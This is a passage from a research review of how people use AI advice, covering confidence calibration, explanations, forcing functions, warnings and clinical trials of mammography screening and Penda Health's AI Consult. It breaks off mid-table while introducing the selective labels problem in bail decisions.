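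This gain disappears if the program is overconfident. If it reports 95 percent confidence on the hard quarter of cases, where it is right 63 percent of the time, she will sensibly follow it in every case, and the pair will be right on 90 percent of them. She could learn to treat "95 percent" as a warning, but only if she finds out how those cases ended.

People can do well with a reasonably calibrated confidence figure. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer law school entrance test questions. On the beer reviews, workers alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. Workers who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time, and on the other two tasks they also did better than either workers or the AI alone. The conditions were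 favourable, since workers learned the right answer after each case and earned a bonus that they could not get by copying the AI. Every group with the AI saw its confidence, so the experiment can't show how much the confidence contributed.

Language models usually answer in prose without giving a probability, so readers have to infer from the wording how sure the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), which shares two researchers with the picture-sorting study described earlier, tested how well people do this. The researchers showed 301 online participants answers and explanations that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now outdated, gave to exam and trivia questions. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence,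 the probability it assigned to its own answer, which participants never saw.

In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So the models' internal confidence contained useful information about their reliability that the text didn't convey. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

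Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the text sounds more certain than the model's confidence justifies. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so models learn to write them. And once a model has produced an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it.

When the researchers had the models begin their responses with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", participants' confidence rose and fell accordingly. The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, participants were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. This was a simulation from existing responses, so no participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its internal confidence.

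Judging the model better did not lead participants to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, where they also gave their own answers, they agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent. Learning that an answer is doubtful helps little if you don't have a better one, though a doctor may have one, and if not, she can often order a test.

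*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that problems as different as factual errors and stereotyped stories are all forms of miscalibration, and that developers should make calibration a main target when they train and evaluate language models.

### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to expose bad reasoning. If a program classifies a scan as showing cancer because of a harmless scar, a radiologist who sees that reason in the explanation can reject the answer.

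Bansal and colleagues tested whether people became more accurate when the AI gave explanations along with its answer and confidence. The screen highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer on the reviews, and gave a short written argument on the law school questions. Neither kind of explanation improved accuracy, which on the beer reviews was 88 percent with highlighted words and 89 percent without. Workers who saw the explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, most clearly on the beer reviews and the law school questions.

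The quality of the explanations wasn't the problem. A researcher wrote the law school arguments with help from a test preparation book, including a plausible argument for each wrong choice, so when the AI chose wrongly, workers read a well-written case for the wrong answer. Replacing the AI's highlights on the reviews with a researcher's made no significant difference either.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) examines why explanations might persuade people. The researchers asked 200 online participants whether twelve used cars were each worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's, and could then change their own. Half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers had altered some of the input data so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, a participant gave up about one right answer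 and corrected 0.6 wrong ones.

Participants who found the AI easier to understand also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. Those who held either view more strongly tended to abandon more correct answers. Among participants with similar views on both, those who found the AI easier to understand tended to abandon fewer. This suggests that explanations can help people spot errors but also make them less inclined to look for them.

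But the evidence that the explanations themselves did harm is weak. The correlation between seeing explanations and giving up right answers was about 0.1, which could easily arise by chance with 200 people. Participants also rated the AI after finishing the task, so some may have called it competent because they had followed it.

Among professionals, explanations have usually added little to the AI's answer. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent on their own and 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction. When they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the AI, it was 88.5 percent, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

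The largest of these tests with clinicians also included a faulty AI. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. All the clinicians read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An ordinary AI with image-based explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided baseline. A systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

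*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice to keep the study short, as its researchers acknowledge. Its result shows that explanations can reduce underreliance, but not whether the same explanations would also have persuaded people to accept wrong advice.

People's ratings of explanations can also mislead. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to one of three kinds of explanation. Understanding, trust and satisfaction were highest among those who saw altered images showing what would have changed the AI's answer. More trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the AI too little.

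### Explanations that a reader can check

Explanations reduce overreliance when they make a wrong answer easy to spot. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked 731 online workers, across five experiments, to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some workers also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. If the exit was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

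In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often workers accepted wrong exits. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it led workers to accept wrong exits less often. Checking a route in a small maze was about as hard as solving the maze, but in a large one, following a coloured line to see whether it crossed a wall took far less effort than starting from scratch.

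The researchers then changed how hard the explanation was to check. When they wrote the same route in words ("left, up, right, up"), workers accepted wrong exits as often as with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version. Workers also over-relied less when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

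Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice about effort, so people check when checking is easy or a mistake would have serious consequences. This explains most of the other results. Highlighting words in a beer review saves little work, because the worker still has to read the review. A list of the features that lowered a car's estimated price may be accurate even when the estimate is wrong. An image marking the areas a program relied on doesn't establish that the program's conclusion about them is correct.

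However, wrong answers in the maze task were unusually easy to catch, because each came with a visible mistake. Few medical explanations include anything as easy to check as the maze's walls. The closest may be a specific claim about the patient. If a language model bases its diagnosis on a low potassium level, a doctor can look up the level in seconds. If the level was normal, she has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. If it was low, she still has to decide whether it supports the diagnosis, since an argument for a wrong diagnosis can easily include true facts.

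The physicians in Lahore couldn't check the most important part of the explanation, the electromyogram behind the planted error. A hospital could require software to link each claim like this in an explanation to its source record, and to mark any claim without one.

### Making people stop and think

Designers can try to make people check an answer when they otherwise wouldn't. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt a quick decision so that people think about it. In one, participants saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In another, they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

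The 199 participants were online workers who looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of meals and always explained its suggestions. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in one version with the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, or had no AI at all. These are the results for picking the right ingredient:

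| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly.

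Forcing functions helped participants when the AI was wrong but hardly changed overall accuracy, so participants must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases they picked the right ingredient in about 67 percent of meals with a forcing function and 72 percent without. If those effects stayed the same with an AI that was wrong in only 5 percent of cases, a forcing function would lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. This estimate depends on rounded figures, but it agrees with the earlier arithmetic for answering first.

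Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study found the forcing designs more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but not to a statistically significant degree, even though the study is often cited as showing that people dislike being made to think. The better evidence for a conflict between preference and performance is that participants who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

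The benefit may also depend on the person. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who said they enjoy demanding mental work did significantly better when the AI was wrong. On picking the right ingredient, they and the other participants improved by similar amounts.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, which tested something close to the answer-first design, physicians who answered before seeing a language model's analysis did no better than those who saw it from the start. Matschak and colleagues propose going further and making people justify any change of mind in the AI's favour. That could help in tasks like theirs, where participants gave up more right answers than wrong ones. It would probably do harm among radiologists like those who read the knee scans, who already rejected most of the AI's good advice.

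### Warnings

A warning is cheap and takes almost no time. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested two kinds of warning in three experiments with students and online participants, who played the part of doctors diagnosing an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue and had to say whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, all of which were 60 percent one colour and 40 percent the other. The participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

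In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80 percent were correct. In the second and third, they gave a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives error rates on the type of sample the AI always got wrong.

| | With the AI | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
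| Experiment 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: told neither | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: warned | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: not warned | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: warned | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

With the same wording, the general warning worked in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. People who never had the AI found these samples easy, so even the warned participants made many mistakes they would have avoided without the AI.

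Vicente and Matute recommend telling people the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, but their data only weakly support this. People told "20% wrong" did better than people told nothing, but the difference between the error and accuracy wordings was small enough to be due to chance.

The last column shows that some participants also kept making the AI's mistake after the AI was gone, as if they had learned it as a rule. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning made significantly more errors after it was gone than people who had never had it. People who had been warned did not, so the warning may have protected their later judgement even though it didn't help them much while they were using the AI.

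In the first experiment, participants who were told nothing estimated afterwards that the AI was wrong 22 percent of the time, not far from the true figure of 17 percent. Ignorance of its error rate therefore can't explain why people followed it. But knowing the rate didn't tell them which cases it got wrong. Nor would the AI course that the physicians in Lahore had taken, or the AI Act's requirement that people overseeing a system stay aware of automation bias.

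A more specific warning might work better. The AI in these experiments failed only when the two colours were fairly close, so a warning on those samples alone would have shown participants when the AI might be wrong. Matschak and colleagues suggest warnings of this kind, such as a note that an explanation may be imprecise "in cases like this". A hospital could write them if it recorded where its program had failed, but the warnings wouldn't cover weaknesses that nobody had noticed.

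### An answer, a flag or a counter-argument

A program can also point to a problem without recommending what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two approaches with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. At certain critical moments, players saw either the best move (an action signal) or only a message that the decision was important (an attention signal). In other games they had no help.

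Showing players the best move (an action signal) improved that move the most, but they then made more mistakes on the following moves and took longer over them. A message without a move (an attention signal) helped less with the current move but led to stronger play afterwards. Both were better than no help. Expert players got more than 70 percent of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone, while weaker players got less and often needed to see the move itself.

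The advice in this experiment was almost always right, so the later mistakes were not overreliance in the usual sense. A strong chess move is often part of a plan, and a player who copies it may not know the plan. Something similar could happen to a doctor who starts a treatment on a program's advice and must then manage complications she hadn't thought through. This problem is less likely to affect a radiologist, whose next scan belongs to a different patient.

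People also draw conclusions when an attention signal doesn't appear. A chess player who sees no message may relax, and a radiologist may do the same when a program leaves a scan unmarked. The screening readers in the study by Taib and colleagues missed far more cancers on scans where the AI had failed to mark the tumour. A flag without a diagnosis would not have prevented those misses. Flags also take time to investigate, which makes them a poor choice for a pilot seconds from a collision.

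A designer can instead keep the program's answer on the screen and add the case against it. In one version of their experiment, Bansal and colleagues highlighted words supporting both the AI's answer and the alternative. In a pilot study with beer reviews, this made workers less likely to follow the AI's mistakes than one-sided highlighting did, but they also gained less from its correct answers. The researchers then showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. Workers agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

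The counts help explain why. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 50 beer reviews, and 7 of those 8 were among the 25 on which it was least confident. But it was right on the other 18 of those 25, so a worker who became generally more sceptical would have lost more right answers than she gained. The counter-argument had to help her tell the 7 wrong answers from the 18 right ones, and apparently it didn't do that well enough.

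A stricter design would remove the verdict and leave only evidence, questions or criticism of the doctor's reasoning. She then couldn't copy the program's answer, although a one-sided list of evidence may reveal it. This design is most promising when the doctor is about as good as the program, because she can then make use of a hint. If she is right on 80 percent of scans and the program on 99 percent, hiding its answer would deprive her patients of its main benefit. That loss may be worth accepting in training, as the results from the medical students in China suggest.

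## Better decisions and better outcomes: trials in clinics and cancer screening

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first program for computer-aided detection in mammography, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. In early tests on old mammograms, the software marked many tumours that radiologists had missed at the time. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for its use, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

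Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) then checked what happened in practice at 43 centres in three American states, seven of which had adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. Those seven found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before they adopted it and 4.20 afterwards. Their specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by about a fifth.

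Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) also found no gain when they examined more than 600,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without the software. Those who read some mammograms with it and some without missed a larger share of cancers when they used it. Lack of practice and older software therefore seem unlikely to explain the earlier result. Neither study was randomised, so the centres and patients may have differed in other ways, but together the studies covered about a million mammograms, which makes a large benefit unlikely. One likely reason for the lack of benefit is that the software also marked most healthy mammograms, so radiologists got used to dismissing its marks.

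Three claims are easy to confuse: that the machine is accurate, that people make better decisions with it, and that patients end up healthier. The case for approval rested mostly on the first. Fenton and Lehman tested the second and found that it didn't follow from the first. It didn't follow in the trial by Goh and colleagues either, where access to an accurate model barely changed physicians' scores. Even the first claim may fail when a program is used in a new hospital. Sánchez cites a sepsis model already in clinical use. In an independent test, it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

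Better decisions don't necessarily lead to better outcomes. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors performing colonoscopies found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 percent of patients with a detection program and 40.4 percent without it. Most of the extra adenomas were small. Finding them probably prevents some cancers, but the researchers didn't measure how many patients later developed cancer or died of it.

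### Newer programs for breast screening

Current programs for reading mammograms are much better than those that Fenton and Lehman studied. Two very large European studies have tested them in live screening, but only the Swedish one, MASAI, was randomised.

| | MASAI (Sweden) | PRAIM (Germany) |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 105,915 | 461,818 |
| Who decided whether to use the AI | Random assignment | The radiologists |
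| What the AI did | Chose one or two readers and supported detection | Tagged normal mammograms and questioned some that radiologists had cleared |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, without AI | 5.0 | 5.7 (adjusted) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI | 6.4 | 6.7 (adjusted) |

In MASAI, two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group. In the other group, the AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers, so the trial tested triage and a second opinion together and can't show how much each contributed. Radiologists did 44 percent less reading in the AI group, which implies that about one mammogram in eight had two readers.

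Finding more cancers at screening is a better decision. The number of interval cancers, which appear between screens, is closer to a measure of outcomes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and the upper limit of the confidence interval, an 18 percent increase, was just below that threshold.

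The result is good news for a service short of radiologists, because screening with AI did about as well with far less human reading. It doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers, because the difference was about 11 women in a trial of more than 100,000, and the data are consistent with anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless says that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12 percent.

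With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms in that time. Some would have turned up at the next screen or later, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were overdiagnosed and had treatment they didn't need.

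The trial's figures for sensitivity, 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, are not enough to settle the matter. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had found its 6.4 cancers per 1,000 but had the same rate of interval cancers as the group without AI, 1.76 per 1,000, its sensitivity would have been about 78 percent. So about two thirds of the improvement would have appeared even if the AI had prevented no interval cancers. More hopefully, the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), and higher sensitivity for invasive cancer, which is more often dangerous. But Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

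### An alert after the radiologist has decided

The German study is closer to a pure second opinion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) describes a program that tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal before anyone read them. The program also had a "safety net" for the 1.5 percent it rated most suspicious. A radiologist first read such a mammogram without help. If she cleared it, the program showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and she could then keep her answer or change it. The same radiologist therefore used both concurrent presentation (the normal tag) and sequential presentation (the safety net) in a day's work.

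| Safety net, among 260,739 women in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Mammograms suspicious enough to trigger it | 3,959 |
| Alerts shown, because the radiologist had cleared the mammogram | 2,233 |
| Alerts accepted | 1,077 |
| Women recalled | 541 |
| Cancers found | 204 |

In Germany, about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 122 in Aberdeen, where the AI flagged far more women. An alert that is right one time in 11 is worth a radiologist's time, and the German radiologists typically spent 99 seconds on mammograms with a safety-net alert, compared with 16 seconds on those tagged as normal. They still rejected more than half of the alerts. When the study appeared, nobody knew how many of the rejected alerts had been correct, and panels elsewhere have dismissed AI-flagged images that did show cancer.

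A second radiologist also read each mammogram and may have flagged some of the 204 cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate the effect when they write that these cancers would have gone undetected without the alerts. The alerts still seem to explain much of the overall gain, since they led to the detection of about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women and the total difference between the groups was 1.0.

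That difference depends on a statistical adjustment. Radiologists could choose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, and some used it to read those tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI group therefore contained more healthy women. Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis and give more weight to comparisons in which the same pairs of radiologists had read similar mammograms both ways. After this adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6 percent higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). Several checks supported the method, but a randomised trial would not have needed it. Some of the researchers also worked for the company that makes the AI software.

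The increase of one cancer per 1,000 women included about 0.6 cases per 1,000 of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers was smaller and could have been due to chance. Figures for interval cancers, which would help to show whether the women benefited, were still two or three years away.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, covers two more prospective studies. In Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, radiologists found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with no clear change in recalls. This arrangement is the most similar to the old computer-aided detection, but the result is better. In Sweden, one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04). The reviewers averaged these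 results with MASAI's but advise against using the average, because the studies tested different things. AI can successfully replace a radiologist by matching her results, but it has to improve them to be useful as an adviser.

There is now good reason to believe the second claim for breast screening, stronger than the evidence on the older software gave. The third claim is plausible but unproven.

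### A tool that waits and a tool that interrupts

A study at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi tested all three claims more fully, because researchers followed the patients as well as the decisions. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. They treat everything from coughs to chest pain, often with no specialist to ask.

Penda introduced its first version of AI Consult in February 2024. A clinician who wanted advice clicked a button in the patient's record, chose a topic and read the answer. Penda's own reviewers checked 100 cases, rated 85 of the responses above neutral and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60 percent of visits, and often didn't act on correct advice. Korom and colleagues blame the design, which made clinicians interrupt the visit to ask for help. Any tool that waits for a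 request also fails to reach the clinicians who most need a second opinion, because those who are confidently wrong have no reason to ask.

The second version checks the record in the background and interrupts only for a red alert. Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The software now runs whenever the clinician completes a field. Early testers also paused after each entry to wait for a possible alert, so Penda added a green tick to show that they could continue.

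Many clinicians at Penda ignored the alerts at first. Between 35 and 40 percent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both among clinicians who could see the alerts and among those for whom the software ran silently. Penda then sent in colleagues as coaches, discussed real cases in training sessions and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20 percent among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40 percent among the others.

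### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool checked the notes from 5,666 visits for errors.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to prevent one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
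| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

Going by these figures, the reviewers saw treatment errors in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and still saw them in 49 percent with it. The coaching seems to have mattered a great deal, since in the month before it began, treatment errors were only 4 percent lower with the tool, a difference that could have been chance.

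The reviewers judged visits from the notes alone. This is a serious weakness because AI Consult also reads the notes and prompts clinicians to fill in what is missing. By the end of the study, notes were typically about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If a clinician would have examined a child's chest with or without the tool, but recorded the exam only after an alert, the reviewers could count one error fewer even though the care was the same. Some of the improvement was probably real, since the reviewers also found fewer wrong medicines and wrong main diagnoses. But pairs of reviewers agreed only modestly better than chance on whether a visit contained any error. OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, funded the study, and several of its staff were among the authors.

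Penda called patients eight days later but reached only about 39 percent of them. Among those it reached, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance.

### What happened to the patients

A randomised trial followed almost immediately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports how researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. They telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which covered returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who didn't know which officers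 had the tool judged each case.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, however, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures, without mentioning that the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool.

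The two results can both be correct. Suppose that treatment fails for 3 percent of patients at a busy clinic and 1 percent at a quiet one, and that the tool lowers these rates to 2.5 and 0.8 percent. If 800 of 1,000 patients with the tool attend the busy clinic, but only 500 of 1,000 patients without it do, the overall failure rates are 2.2 percent with the tool and 2.0 percent without, although the tool helped at both clinics. The real groups were also spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another, 90 saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison. It suggests a benefit, but it is also compatible with no effect or a slight harm.

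Physicians who reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and documentation of officers who had the tool. But the researchers found little change in specific actions. Officers gave antibiotics to 79 percent of patients with a high fever without the tool and 76 percent with it. Officers with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in young children. Some of these groups were small, so the researchers could have missed real differences, but the results add to the suspicion that the notes improved more than the care.

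### Why the patients did no better, or seemed not to

The researchers mainly attribute the uncertain result to how seldom treatment fails in primary care. They had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2 percent to 1 percent, so it would probably have missed a smaller but still worthwhile benefit, such as preventing one failure in five. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The rarity of failures explains the uncertainty but is not evidence that the tool helps.

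Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that any benefit might be small because many primary care patients have illnesses that get better by themselves. For example, a child with a cold still recovers if the officer makes the error of prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic. About 60 percent of the patients in the trial had a fever or an infection, so this probably applies to a large share of them.

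A two-week follow-up can also miss harm that appears later. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and through her stethoscope she heard a sound that can indicate a heart defect. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. If she had sent the boy home and his cold had cleared up, his case might well have been recorded as a success in a telephone call after 14 days. One case can't show how often this happens, but a two-week follow-up could also miss untreated high blood pressure and diabetes, which may do no obvious harm for years.

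The outcome measure may even have counted against some good decisions. In the earlier study, 7.9 percent of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3 percent of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were judging whether they got the medicine they expected. If an officer follows the tool and refuses an unnecessary antibiotic, the patient may therefore come back dissatisfied, and the trial could have counted that visit as a failure.

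The remaining explanation is underreliance, meaning that officers didn't act on the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 19.5 percent, partly followed 57.3 percent and ignored 23.2 percent. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in only 28 percent of cases.

Some evidence suggests that this mattered. In the earlier study, treatment errors fell clearly only after Penda began coaching. In the trial, Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives for officers to use the tool, because they wanted to see what would happen under ordinary conditions. That makes the result more realistic, but it also means they measured the benefit of installing the tool, which may be smaller than the benefit of following it.

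The comparison group may also have been unusually good. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, and officers with and without the tool worked in the same buildings and could talk to each other. The earlier rollout had ended only four days before the trial began. Clinicians in that rollout had learned to avoid some errors before any alert appeared: the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45 to 35 percent. Any who were then randomly assigned to the group without the tool may have kept those habits.

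The next step depends on which explanation is right. If failures are rare, researchers need a much larger trial. If most patients recover anyway, they should study sicker patients or follow people for longer. If officers ignore good advice, a larger trial of the same arrangement would mostly measure the same problem more precisely. The unfollowed alerts deserve the most attention, because Penda has already shown it can reduce them.

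The trial's estimated range, from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, makes a large benefit unlikely. But the model costs four cents per patient. If the central estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 is right, preventing each one costs about eight dollars in model fees, plus the cost of software and staff. Officers with the tool also spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. Even a small benefit would justify the cost, provided the tool does no rare but serious harm. Reviewers linked none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions during the trial to the tool, although a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

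### Time saved

A second opinion can also be useful if it saves time without changing accuracy. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for sale in Europe for medical use. Johannes Knitza and colleagues asked 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written cases of rare rheumatic or inflammatory disease, either with the program or with their usual resources.

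| | With Prof. Valmed | Usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis in first place | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Right diagnosis among the first three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant, but the difference in time was. The program alone put the right diagnosis first in 33.3 percent of attempts, which is what it would score if it always solved one of the three cases and never the other two. That was better than the physicians' first answers, before they had consulted anything. But although the program was certified for sale, it was no more accurate on these cases than physicians using their usual resources, so the result does not show doctors failing to use a more accurate machine.

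The trial used only three cases, so its result is weak evidence of how the program would do on others. An earlier trial by some of the same researchers, *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues), was more favourable. Students have more to gain than more experienced clinicians from a program of a given accuracy, and the two trials may also have used programs of different quality.

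Physicians' confidence rose more than their accuracy when they used Prof. Valmed. Their accuracy rose from 22 to 33 percent, while their average confidence rose from 39 to 57 percent. A physician who saves two minutes but is too sure of a wrong diagnosis may not order the test that would have corrected it. The trial couldn't measure this because it used written cases, which end with the diagnosis.

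Machine second opinions can take up clinicians' time or save it. Visits in the first Penda study typically lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without, mostly because clinicians were dealing with its alerts. In the randomised trial, visits lasted about 11 minutes in both groups. In MASAI, radiologists did 44 percent less reading and found more cancers. Whether patients benefit from the time saved depends on how the clinic uses it. A screening service that is short of radiologists can clear its backlog, spend longer on difficult mammograms, or employ fewer radiologists.

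## Decisions without an answer key: courts and child protection

In medicine, a biopsy or a later scan often shows whether a doctor was right, but a judge who decides about bail may never find out. If she keeps a defendant in jail until his trial, nobody can observe whether he would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Outcomes are known only for the people the judge released, and she didn't choose them at random.

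This can make a comparison between a judge and a risk score badly misleading. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and police rearrest 7 of them before trial. A researcher then works out what would have happened if the court had instead released the 70 defendants with the lowest risk scores.

| | Defendants | Arrested again |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and score both release | 55 | 4 |
| Only the judge releases | 15 | 3 |
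| Only the score releases | 15 | Unknown |
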